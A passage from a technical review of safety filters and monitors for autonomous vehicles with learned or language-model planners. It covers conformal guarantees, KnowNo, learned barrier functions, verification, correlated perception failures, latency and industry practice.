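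The first theorem has problems too. Its proof treats the human driver's path as the right answer, and the calibration assumes that all recorded paths are safe. But SafePath requires a safe path to obey traffic law and keep a safe distance, which many human drivers in recorded traffic don't do.

The theorem also holds only if the candidates include a safe path. If the first model proposes only unsafe paths in 5% of scenes, no method of selection can find a safe one more than 95% of the time. When the researchers tested the promise, they added the recorded path to the candidates, which a vehicle on the road could not do. Even so, the sets contained the recorded path only 87% of the time when the promised rate was 90%, and 37% when it was 50%. With 5,000 calibration cases, chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap.

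### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an earlier system for robot arms that avoids the error in SafePath's second theorem. A language model proposes four next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then forms a set of these options. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it should ask which to use.

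The task-completion theorem holds because the language model never chooses from a set with several options. If the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the step, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from the set. The fifth option covers scenes in which all four proposals are wrong. Ren and colleagues also choose a stricter threshold to account for unlucky calibration sets, so with 400 cases their guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets.

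The drawback is that the robot can ask for help often. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of 50 trials but asked for help in 92% of them. Without help, it succeeded in 38%. With a weaker language model, the guarantee still holds, but the robot asks more often.

When Doula and colleagues tested KnowNo on driving decisions, it referred every one to a person. A robot arm can wait for an answer, but a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m in the five seconds a passenger might need to look up and understand the question. The car would need a fail-safe manoeuvre in the meantime.

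KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene completely. If that text left out a pedestrian, the options offered to the person would too, although a passenger might see the pedestrian through the window.

### Ten per cent per decision

A 10% error rate may be acceptable for sorting toy food, but a vehicle that makes five decisions a second makes 18,000 an hour, so it would average 1,800 errors in that time. Most would not cause a crash, because the next decision comes 0.2 seconds later and the road is often empty. Errors tend to come in runs, since consecutive scenes are similar. A run is more dangerous than the same number of errors spread over an hour, because no good decision comes in between to correct the first.

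A lower error rate requires more data. For one error an hour, α must be 1/18,000, or about 0.006%, and the engineers need at least 17,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the required score is higher than any in the record, so the set has to include every option. SafePath's 5,000 cases could support a rate of 1 in 5,001 at best, or about 3.6 errors an hour. One error per 1,000 hours would require about 18 million cases, all exchangeable with the traffic the vehicle will meet.

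For tasks with several steps, KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one case and scores it by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. This handles the dependence between steps, because whole drives can be exchangeable even when consecutive frames are not. But for an hour of driving, the score would be the lowest of 18,000 confidence values, and the resulting threshold would probably be so loose that nearly every prediction set contained nearly every option. At a 10% error rate, one drive in ten could still include an error.

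### Calibrating an alarm for unsafe paths

A more direct approach is to judge the path that the vehicle is about to drive. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, drew the planned path on the camera image and asked a vision-language model whether it was safe. They then calibrated the answer so that, under exchangeability,

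P(no alarm | the path leads to a collision) ≤ 10%

This is still an average, but it covers only the dangerous paths, so good results on easy scenes can't hide failures on them. To find out which paths were dangerous, the researchers drove them in CARLA for 2.5 seconds. They used situations with sudden braking, pedestrians on the road and walls, and tested the monitor on 15,321 frames from scenarios that it had not seen during calibration. The results for the model Qwen3-VL-8B were:

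| Version | Unsafe paths with an alarm | Safe paths with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| One threshold for safe and unsafe paths | 70.9% | 15.4% |
| Separate thresholds, same for all scenes | 77.5% | 27.7% |
| Complete method | 89.6% | 51.8% |

The model on its own missed almost every collision. Its internal numbers held more information than its answers, and a simple classifier trained on those numbers produced much more useful scores. The complete method also gives more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the current one.

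The version with separate thresholds for all scenes should have caught 90% if the data had been exchangeable. It caught 77.5%, which shows how far the catch rate can fall below the promised one when the vehicle meets new scenarios. The complete method came close to 90%, but Marques and colleagues note that its results are sensitive to its settings, and its theorem also requires exchangeability.

The alarm would be hard to use as it stands, because it goes off for half of all safe paths, and a vehicle that braked at every alarm would hardly move. In the test, where 16% of the paths were unsafe, three out of four alarms were false. If one path in 1,000 were unsafe and the alarm's error rates stayed the same, there would be almost 600 false alarms for every real one.

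The 2.5-second limit creates the same horizon problem as in reachability analysis. In the car-following case, if the car ahead holds its speed, the path counts as safe until about three seconds into the acceleration. That is 1.5 seconds after the last moment when braking would guarantee that the ego vehicle stops in time, so even a perfectly calibrated alarm would come too late.

### Learning a safety value from images

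Learned filters are designed to keep the structure of a barrier or a Hamilton-Jacobi value without requiring anyone to write the equations. A Hamilton-Jacobi value measures how much margin remains if the vehicle takes the best available actions. Most learned filters work inside a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how that list will change after each action.

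*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter for a robot arm that picks up an open bag without spilling its contents. People label recorded images as "failed" or "not failed", and a network learns to recognise failure in the latent state. The program then tries out actions inside the world model and learns a safety value Q(z, a), which estimates the smallest margin that will remain if the robot takes action a in state z and acts as safely as it can afterwards. During operation, the filter corrects the planner's actions as an ordinary barrier filter does, with Q in place of the formula.

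Earlier latent filters switched abruptly to a safe action, which often stopped the robot from finishing its task. Nakamura and colleagues found two reasons why these filters could not correct actions gradually. First, the failure label jumps from safe to failed, so the safety value hardly changes until the last moment. Second, the filters were trained mainly on very cautious actions, so their estimates were unreliable for the actions the planner was likely to propose. Their method smooths the jump and adds examples of the planner's actions to the training data. On a real robot arm, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 38% to 80%.

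One run in five still failed, and the researchers acknowledge that neural approximations of this kind lack formal guarantees. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the filter can distinguish only what the latent state preserves. If the compression drops a car's brake lights, the filter may be unable to distinguish a braking car from a coasting one, and no amount of training on that latent state will fix this.

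The world model's predictions can also be wrong, and those errors carry over into the learned safety value. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the filter compares each prediction with the next image, uses conformal prediction to build a range of plausible latent states, and then uses the lowest safety value in that range. The filter becomes more cautious after poor predictions, but it can't react until some errors have occurred.

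A filter trained on one vehicle may also not work on another. The same gripper movement can be safe for one robot arm and cause a collision for an arm with longer links, just as a gap that is safe for a car may be too short for a loaded lorry. In *CrossSafe* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai gave the filter a description of each robot's body. They trained it on four two-armed robots at a time, and it reduced collisions on a fifth that was left out of the training.

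### Constraints in ordinary language

Most learned filters enforce a fixed constraint. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) presents a filter that can take a new constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". Its safety value depends on both the images and the sentence, and it was trained on simulated robot arms. A passenger might one day use something similar to tell a car to keep well away from horses.

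In a task where the arm had to move a block past other objects, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of runs. It also reduced task completion from 100% to 40%. When the researchers gave the filter the exact position of every object, collisions stayed at 46%, so poor vision can't be the main reason for the remaining collisions.

The filter did respond to the words. In scenes with two objects, where the controller headed for one or the other, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%. With objects not in the training scenes, collisions with the named object rose to 52%. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter does not guarantee the robot will obey a constraint.

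Training requires a reliable way to identify failures. The researchers used the simulator for this because none of the eleven vision-language models they tested was good enough. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of failures in images. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised none, which fits its 4.6% in the driving test.

### Trust scores

A trust score estimates how reliable a language model's statements are and gives them more or less influence on the plan. In *C-TRAIL* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model states where each nearby vehicle is in relation to the ego vehicle, for instance "ahead" or "left behind", and recommends an action. The system asks five times and measures how well the answers agree:

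agreement = share of the most common answer − 0.3 × entropy

Entropy measures how scattered the answers are. Five identical answers give an agreement of 1. If four answers are "ahead" and one is "left ahead", the entropy is 0.50 and the agreement is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. The system then lowers the score if the recommended action doesn't fit the vehicle's motion.

C-TRAIL's trust score affects how widely a search program explores possible sequences of actions. When trust is high, the search concentrates on the model's recommendation. C-TRAIL does not block unsafe actions, so it is not strictly a safety filter.

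To test the score, the researchers replaced 40% of the model's stated relations with random wrong ones, starting at the fourth step of a simulated highway drive. Trust fell from 0.87 to 0.43 by the tenth step. Each step lasts one second, so a car at 20 m/s would travel 120 m while trust was falling. Random errors are easier to detect than a consistent hallucination. If the model gave the same wrong answer all five times, its answers would agree perfectly. The relations describe only position, so they would not include the false belief that the car ahead is pulling away, and accelerating at 2 m/s² is physically possible.

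Trust weighting raised the planning success rate on the highway from 72.4% to 88.3%. Success seems to mean staying within 2 m of a reference path, so these figures don't measure collisions. A planning step took 14 to 18 seconds, although the system is designed to replan every 5 to 10 seconds. Cui, Tang and colleagues suggest storing answers or running a smaller model on the vehicle.

### What it would take to verify a learned filter

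Engineers can sometimes prove that a learned barrier is valid. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a proof requires. The equations of motion and the safe set must be known. The barrier must be negative in every unsafe state. In every state where the barrier is zero or positive, some available command must satisfy the barrier condition. Testing even a million states is not enough, because the condition could fail between them.

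The program divides the states into small regions and computes linear bounds on the network's output and slope in each one. If the condition holds even in the worst case these bounds allow, it holds for the whole region. If not, the program splits the region and checks the smaller ones.

The simple headway barrier, h = d − 1.2·v, shows how this can expose a mistake. With the strongest available braking, 6 m/s², the condition from the car-following case becomes

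w − v + 7.2 + 0.2·(d − 1.2·v) ≥ 0

For gaps of 29 to 31 m and speeds of 19 to 21 m/s for both cars, the worst value is about 6, so the region passes. If the vehicle ahead is moving at only 0 to 1 m/s, even the best value is about −9, so the region fails. This is the case of the stationary lorry, which this barrier does not handle. A learned barrier could contain the same mistake, and it would have no readable formula in which someone could notice it.

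The work of verification grows with the size of the network and the number of state variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) adds that most verification methods assume complete knowledge of the system and rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks. A latent state often has 512 numbers or more. Splitting the range of each number in two would give at least 2⁵¹² regions, a number with 155 digits.

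Even with a faster program, a proof about a latent filter would use the world model's equations of motion, so it would apply to the road only if the world model's errors had a known limit. That limit depends on the real world and can't be calculated from the network alone.

| Learned function | Kind of promise | What verification would take |
|---|---|---|
| Small barrier with known equations of motion | Proof, once every region passes | A program such as that of Vertovec and colleagues |
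| Safety value with a conformal error margin | Probability, averaged over cases | Calibration data that represent the traffic the vehicle will meet |
| Latent barrier of Nakamura and colleagues | Measured result | A latent state that preserves every relevant hazard, a limit on the world model's errors, and a check in hundreds of dimensions |
| Language-conditioned filter of Tabbara and colleagues | Measured result | The same for every permitted sentence, and a precise meaning for each |
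| Trust score in *C-TRAIL* | Measured result | A proved link between the score and safety, and a rule that blocks unsafe actions |

### Hazards without an equation

Learned filters can cover hazards that nobody has written as an equation. Nakamura and colleagues needed only images and labels showing whether something had spilled, not a description of how the contents of a soft bag move. A ladder working loose on the roof of the car ahead is a similar hazard on the road. A person can recognise the danger in a video, but the car-following state contains only a gap and two speeds, so it cannot represent the ladder.

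To learn this, a filter needs examples of failure, which are scarce in ordinary driving. To test failure recognition, Tabbara and colleagues generated 5,000 simulated runs, almost 90% of which contained a violation. A developer could also simulate runs with loose ladders, but the filter would then depend on how realistic the ladders were.

A vehicle can use a learned filter without losing the protection of a proved one if the proved filter is applied last. In the car-following case, the barrier that accounts for limited brakes allows an acceleration of up to 0.8 m/s² at the start. A learned filter that recognised the loose ladder could lower the planner's command from 2 m/s² to −1 m/s², and the barrier would leave that unchanged. If the learned filter missed the ladder and left the command at 2 m/s², the barrier would still reduce it to 0.8 m/s².

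## When can a vehicle with a proved filter still crash?

A safety filter is proved to keep the vehicle safe as long as certain assumptions hold, so the vehicle can crash only when at least one of them is false. Rule checks, reachability analysis and barrier functions use different mathematics but rely on roughly the same six assumptions.

| Assumption | One way it fails | Best available remedy |
|---|---|---|
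| Every relevant obstacle is in the filter's input. | The detector overlooks a pedestrian. | A separate detector with known limits, and caution about areas the sensors can't see |
| Other road users stay within the predicted set. | The car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly. | A wider set, a longer gap or a lower speed |
| The vehicle responds as modelled. | Worn brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². | Regular measurement of braking and grip, with a cautious value in the filter |
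| The check finishes in time. | An overloaded computer delays it. | A fixed deadline, after which the vehicle starts the stored fail-safe manoeuvre |
| A fail-safe manoeuvre exists at the start. | A driver switches the system on 10 m behind another car at 20 m/s. | A system that refuses to take over until the check passes |
| The formula captures the harm. | The vehicle brakes for the car ahead, and the car behind hits it. | Extra constraints, and fail-safe manoeuvres that suit the surroundings |

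### Adding up the risks

If all six assumptions hold, there is no crash. Every crash therefore involves at least one failed assumption, and the probability that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(crash) ≤ P(assumption 1 fails) + … + P(assumption 6 fails)

A filter with a probabilistic guarantee needs one more term, the error rate δ that its designers accepted.

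These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that in a million hours of driving, the assumptions fail 10, 5, 1, 1, 0.1 and 2 times, in the order of the table. The total is 19.1 failures, so the vehicle crashes at most about once in 52,000 hours. Making the vehicle model ten times more reliable would lower the total only to 18.2, while the same improvement in perception would lower it to 10.1.

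The true crash rate would be lower than the bound, because a late check on an empty road does no harm. The sum is valid even if the failures are related, as when heavy rain blinds the sensors and lengthens the braking distance. The sum does not include the planner's hallucination rate, but a better planner still helps in practice, since it may steer around a pedestrian the filter has missed.

The individual terms are hard to estimate. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception, deals with errors that become dangerous in sequence. A vehicle that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming car's position, for example, may miscalculate the car's speed and turn left in front of it. The method bounds the probability of such a sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. The formula linking these probabilities can change with driving conditions, so engineers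 can't assume a formula from one setting holds in another.

### A pedestrian missing from the list

Most filters work from a list of obstacles. A rule monitor tests the distance to each one, reachability analysis rules out the positions each might occupy, and a barrier filter adds a constraint for each. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, none of these methods accounts for them, and the check passes. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the obstacles on the list.

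Some fatal crashes have involved obstacles that the automated system missed. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes that had public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

Whether a filter would help in such a case depends on where it gets its facts:

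| Source of the filter's facts | If the planner reasons wrongly about a correct scene | If the planner's perception misses an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors and detector | The filter can block the command. | The filter can block the command if its own detector finds the obstacle. |
| The planner's perception | The filter can block the command. | The filter approves the command. |
| The language model's statements | The filter may use the same false statement. | The filter approves the command unless the model guesses that something is there. |

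The same comparison applies to deliberate manipulation, since filters can also be attacked. A filter contains the effect of an input that misleads the planner only if that input does not also mislead the filter.

### A filter with its own detector

Perception Simplex adds a simple obstacle detector to an ordinary driving system. The detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and separates obstacles from the ground by the angles between neighbouring laser points. It doesn't identify the obstacles, because a vehicle can avoid them without that information. If the detector finds an obstacle that the main system has missed and a collision is possible, the vehicle brakes.

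Unlike a neural network, the detector is simple enough for engineers to derive its limits. It always finds an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ a·x + b

where a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. A low obstacle has to be closer before detection is certain. The detection distance, minus a safety margin, gives the stopping distance D available to the vehicle, and with it a maximum safe speed:

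v = √((B·L)² + 2·B·D) − B·L

B is the braking rate and L is the longest delay before braking starts. For an obstacle 0.75 m high, a braking rate of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s, at which the vehicle needs about 21 m to stop. The ego vehicle in the car-following case travels at 20 m/s, which is above that limit. Its braking rate of 6 m/s² and reaction time of 0.4 seconds would lower the limit to about 13.7 m/s.

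In 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them to the detector's output. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting an obstacle into pieces. They concluded that the detector had missed none. The same vehicle appears in frame after frame, so the 7,565 cases are not independent. If they were, the result would suggest a miss rate below about 1 in 2,500.

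The researchers also ran 2,400 simulations, some with obstacles deleted from the main system's output. Below the safe speed, the filtered car did as well as a car that braked from the start. But the theorem covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not apply to a pedestrian who steps into the road, even if the lidar detects them perfectly.

### Sharing some of the planner's perception

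A separate detector can make the vehicle overcautious because the detector lacks information the planner has. The Perception Simplex filter has no lane information, so it may brake for a car parked safely beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) shows which of the planner's outputs such a filter can use without losing its guarantee against missed obstacles.

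The driving system can be drawn as a graph in which an arrow means that one function depends on another. The filter may use lane detection if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other. If the obstacle detector misses a car but the lanes are correct, the filter still works. The filter must not use anything that the obstacle detector relies on, such as a program that cleans up the sensor data, because a fault in that program could hide the same car from both the detector and the filter.

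The guarantee covers a failure of obstacle detection alone. If lane detection fails too, a filter that shares it is weaker than a fully separate one. For illustration, suppose a lane error causes a crash 20% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the filter 50% of the time. With both errors, the crash probability is 92% without a filter, 20% with a fully separate filter and 56% with one that shares lane detection. The paper calls the extra risk marginal, which is true only if lane errors rarely mislead the filter or rarely coincide with missed obstacles. The two errors could easily coincide, since mud on a lens can cause both.

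In the CARLA simulator, the researchers made the planner miss a stationary obstacle and ran each version of the system 10 times. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the vehicle crashed in every run without a filter and in none with either filter. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the vehicle never crashed, but the Perception Simplex filter stopped it so often that it finished the route only once. With the filter that used lane information, it finished seven times.

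In a separate test on the nuPlan simulator, the filter also sent the missed obstacle's position to the planner, early enough for the planner to change lanes and complete the route in 29 of 39 runs. Both experiments used stationary obstacles and assumed that no sensor failed.

Lin and colleagues' SanDRA uses the same environment data in the language model's prompt and in the reachability check. It can therefore stop the model from accelerating towards a car listed in the data, but it has no protection against a car that is missing from the data. In the highway tests, the simulator supplied exact data, so the collision-free runs don't test this weakness.

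### Constraints from a language model

A language model can also suggest what might be in parts of the scene the cameras can't see. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense*, built LLM-RCO to do this. One model predicts which hazards an obscured area might contain and how they are moving. Another plans a short series of actions, each with a condition for carrying it out. A fixed program checks these conditions against the latest images. A language model also sets limits on the vehicle's commands to suit the weather, light and traffic.

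LLM-RCO was tested in CARLA with certain objects masked in the camera images. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. With nothing masked, a driving system called InterFuser scored 71. With pedestrians masked, it scored 15 on its own and 20 with LLM-RCO. Adding LLM-RCO raised the score from 36 to 42 with bicycles masked, but left it at 21 with stop signs masked. The results come from three runs and varied by several points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

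The fixed program contributed more than the model's limits on commands. In one comparison using another driving system, TransFuser, adding the program's check raised the score from 15.3 to 26.5, and then adding the limits raised it only to 27.1. With InterFuser, the limits lowered the score slightly.

The test was also easier than a real missed detection because LLM-RCO took control whenever the researchers masked an object, which in effect signaled that something was missing. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian gives no such signal. Guesses about hidden hazards can make a vehicle more careful, but they are not a sound basis for removing a constraint that measurements support.

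### Why two detectors may miss the same pedestrian

Separate detectors are most useful when they make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on an approximate version of this argument to keep testing manageable. They calculate that without it, developers would have to check the perception system on more than a billion hours of driving, about as much as 3.3 million cars do in a year.

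They argue that cameras and lidar tend to make different mistakes in the same bad weather. Rain may make a camera miss an object, while reflections from the drops may make lidar detect an object that isn't there. That is plausible for rain, but lidar can also miss objects. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) reports robot tests that include glass, which lidar fails to detect 18.8% of the time.

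Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, measured how often neural networks make mistakes on the same images. Even when the networks had different designs and training data, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. If two detectors each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

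With a failure rate of p = 1/10,000 and a correlation of ρ = 0.6, both detectors fail together about once in 17,000 cases, 6,000 times as often as independent detectors would. This example does not estimate the rate for cars, because the experiments used small images of characters and everyday objects. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as different sensors would, reduced the correlation but did not remove it. Special training could reduce it to zero, but made the individual networks less accurate.

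How engineers combine the sensors can also affect whether the vehicle crashes. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues against merging cameras, radar and lidar into one picture of the road, because the sensors then overlap without being independent. It proposes separate channels, so that the vehicle can continue safely with radar and lidar if mud gets on the camera. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, add that merging sensor data can mask a fault without revealing which sensor caused it. They have published 94 programs that insert faults into camera, lidar and radar recordings, including combinations of faults, which earlier tests largely neglected. Engineers could use these programs to measure how often a planner and its filter fail together.

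### Making obstacles larger to cover measurement errors

When a detector finds an obstacle but misjudges its position, a filter can compensate by treating the obstacle as larger than it looks. Conformal prediction is one way to choose the margin. In the car-following case, engineers might compare 99 measured gaps with the true ones and find that the 90th smallest overestimate is 2 m. The filter would then subtract 2 m from every measurement, so the 30 m gap would count as 28 m, still above the required 24.7 m. With a 6 m margin, it would count as 24 m, and the ego vehicle would have to drop back.

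*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies this idea to the ellipsoids that a barrier filter places around obstacles. With a chosen probability, the enlarged ellipsoid contains all of the true obstacle's measured points. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), about a robot that balances on a ball, also covers errors in predicted motion. The robot's predictions are wrong whenever an obstacle turns or changes speed, and the error grows with time, so the planner uses a separate margin for each future step.

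*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of possible states instead of obstacle outlines. Its perception system, used to guide aircraft on taxiways, outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the filter restricts the aircraft's actions based on that set. On the road, if the set contained both "the car ahead is holding its speed" and "the car ahead is braking", a cautious filter would allow only actions that are safe in both cases.

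These margins have the same limits as other conformal guarantees, including the need for calibration data that resemble the conditions the vehicle will encounter. They also don't help if the detector misses the obstacle altogether, since there is no outline to enlarge. When a parked van could be hiding a pedestrian, the better remedy is to predict that the hidden space may be occupied and slow the vehicle.

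### Other drivers, weak brakes and unsafe starts

Even with accurate perception, the ego vehicle can crash if the car ahead stops faster than predicted or if its own brakes slow it less than expected. In the car-following case, the safe-distance rule assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 12 m/s². If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the ego vehicle has about 30 m in which to stop. It travels 8 m during its reaction time and brakes at 6 m/s² over the remaining 22 m, so it hits the car at about 12 m/s. A filter could require a gap of 41 m, which is enough to stop behind a stationary object, but other drivers would keep moving into the space.

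Now suppose the car ahead brakes at 12 m/s² as predicted, but the ego vehicle's worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The required gap is then 41.3 m instead of 24.7 m. A filter that still requires only 24.7 m approves a gap of 30 m, and the ego vehicle hits the car ahead at about 9.5 m/s. Engineers can guard against this by estimating grip and braking during the drive and using the low end of the estimate.

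The proof by induction requires a working fail-safe manoeuvre in the first round, so it doesn't hold if the vehicle starts in an unsafe state. In SanDRA's simulations, hard braking made up for starting too close to the car ahead, but a vehicle on a real road might not have time to brake. A system can avoid this by starting from a standstill or by leaving the human driver in control until the safety check passes. It needs the same precaution if its computer restarts while the vehicle is moving.

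### Late answers

SanDRA's reachability check took 0.033 seconds on average, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 0.7 m. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds (111 m), and the small local language model took 0.67 seconds (13 m). The check is fast enough for driving, but a safety proof must use its longest time, not its average. The safe-distance rule allows 8 m for a reaction time of 0.4 seconds. If the check took 0.6 seconds, the vehicle would travel 12 m before reacting, 4 m more than the rule allows. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) found in preliminary robot simulations that noisy or late obstacle data can make filters less safe.

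A slow language model doesn't have to cause a crash. In SanDRA's design, the vehicle uses the fail-safe manoeuvre if the model doesn't answer in time. But the highway tests required a decision every 0.2 seconds, and GPT-4o would have missed that deadline almost every time, so a real car would have kept braking until it stopped. This didn't happen in the tests because the simulator waited for each answer. An entire run covered only six simulated seconds, barely longer than GPT-4o's average response time.

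The filter also has to check each action against the current scene. A lane change that was safe when GPT-4o received the prompt may be impossible 111 m further on.

### Planning early and checking at every step

One way to use a slow model is to have it plan several seconds ahead while a faster program checks that the plan still fits the situation. Qiu and Schotten (2026), in *Steins; Gate Drive*, tested such a design in May 2026. It works as follows:

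1. A program predicts what would happen after each available action. It includes ordinary outcomes, outcomes in which a nearby driver does something awkward, such as braking hard, and outcomes with a hazard, such as a blocked lane.
2. The language model chooses one of these futures. The system stores the choice with an expiry time, a fallback action and conditions for continuing, such as a gap of at least 12 m.
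3. At every step, a program checks the conditions. If they hold, a second call to a language model decides how to apply the plan. If any condition fails or the plan has expired, the vehicle takes the fallback action and the system requests a new plan.

Qiu and Schotten measure delay as the time both model calls take minus the time the stored plan covers. A negative value means that the plan lasts longer than the calls. With GPT-5.4 mini on a simulated highway, they obtained:

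| Time covered by the plan | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s | 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective delay | 3.07 s | 1.97 s | −0.01 s | −3.98 s | −7.79 s |
| Average speed | 73.4 km/h | 70.2 km/h | 68.7 km/h | 67.1 km/h | 50.0 km/h |

So a four-second plan was just long enough to cover the calls. Longer plans made the car slower, because outdated plans led to more cautious driving. The method can't compensate for a very slow model. With DeepSeek-v4-flash and a three-second plan, the effective delay was 51 seconds.

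There were no collisions at any setting, but each setting had only 10 runs of 20 steps, and the simulator provided perfect perception. GPT-5.4 mini also avoided collisions when it simply chose an action at each step, with a delay of 0.97 seconds, so Qiu and Schotten claim no improvement in safety. The results show that early planning can hide a model's delay, with some loss of speed.

The check is also weaker than the formal filters described earlier, because the language model supplies the conditions and a loose one may cancel a plan too late. One published example cancels a plan when the time to collision falls below two seconds. In the car-following case, with an order to accelerate at 2 m/s², that would happen after 3.8 seconds, but the ego vehicle can be sure of stopping in time only if it brakes within the first 1.5 seconds. A vehicle could keep the early planning and replace this check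 with a reachability check or a barrier.

### Harm that the formula leaves out

A filter can work exactly as proved and still cause a crash that its formula doesn't cover. Suppose another car follows the ego vehicle at 20 m/s with a gap of 15 m, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver behind then brakes equally hard, the cars collide after 2.4 seconds, with the rear car travelling 9 m/s faster. If the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind has enough room.

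A filter can reduce this risk by reacting earlier and using the gentlest braking that passes the check. SanDRA's results show that a filter can avoid collisions ahead and still brake abruptly. With set-based prediction and no traffic rules in the check, SanDRA never crashed, but it obeyed the rule against abrupt braking in only about 14 to 16 of every 30 steps. Lin and colleagues explain that it kept larger gaps and often braked unnecessarily to do so.

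Stopping can also leave the vehicle in a dangerous place, such as on a railway crossing or in a motorway lane just beyond a bend. A filter that treats zero speed as safe will allow both stops. To avoid stopping on the crossing, the vehicle may have to drive slowly past it first. Hu, Xu and colleagues note that many systems respond to partial loss of perception by stopping at once, which disrupts traffic. The language models they tested also often planned a stop when the vehicle could have moved.

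Needless stops add up across a fleet. If a filter made one false emergency stop every 100 hours, 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would make 100 of them daily. Engineers could reduce the number by requiring two detectors to agree before the vehicle brakes, but then a pedestrian whom either detector missed would not trigger the brakes. Braking when either detector finds something protects that pedestrian better but produces more false stops. A gentler first response, such as releasing the accelerator while the sensors take another measurement, can ease this tradeoff when there is still enough distance to stop.

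## Do vehicles on the road use such filters, and what do safety standards ask for?

Some vehicles on the road already check a learned planner's trajectory before following it, including Waymo's robotaxis and Mercedes-Benz cars that run NVIDIA's driving software. The companies describe these checks only in outline. They offer no proof of the kind that backs a barrier function, and they don't report how many bad plans the checks catch.

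### What the language models do in the car

By August 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 200 million miles. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the neural network they use. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar readings for fast reactions, and another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, even if the next lane is physically clear. A decoder combines the outputs of both parts and generates the trajectory.

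The language model therefore advises rather than drives. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. In the car-following case, the false statement that the car ahead is pulling away would compete with lidar and radar measurements of the gap and speed. Waymo does not say how far a wrong hint could still move the trajectory.

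NVIDIA (2026) describes its published Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres. Developers train a smaller student model to reproduce the teacher's output, a process called distillation, and the student runs in the car. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such students around late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a different impression in January 2026 when he described a car that runs Alpamayo beside a rule-based system (TechInformed, 2026). NVIDIA's written statements deserve more weight because the company also described the models as teachers in its announcement that month.

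Hallucination rates measured on Alpamayo may not apply to the smaller models distilled from it for use in vehicles. PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, is compressing a model of 10 billion parameters into one of 0.5 billion, according to Auto Connected Car News' *NVIDIA Autonomous News* (2026). The smaller model might lose some of the larger one's knowledge of rare scenes, or some of its faults, and only new tests on the smaller model would show which.

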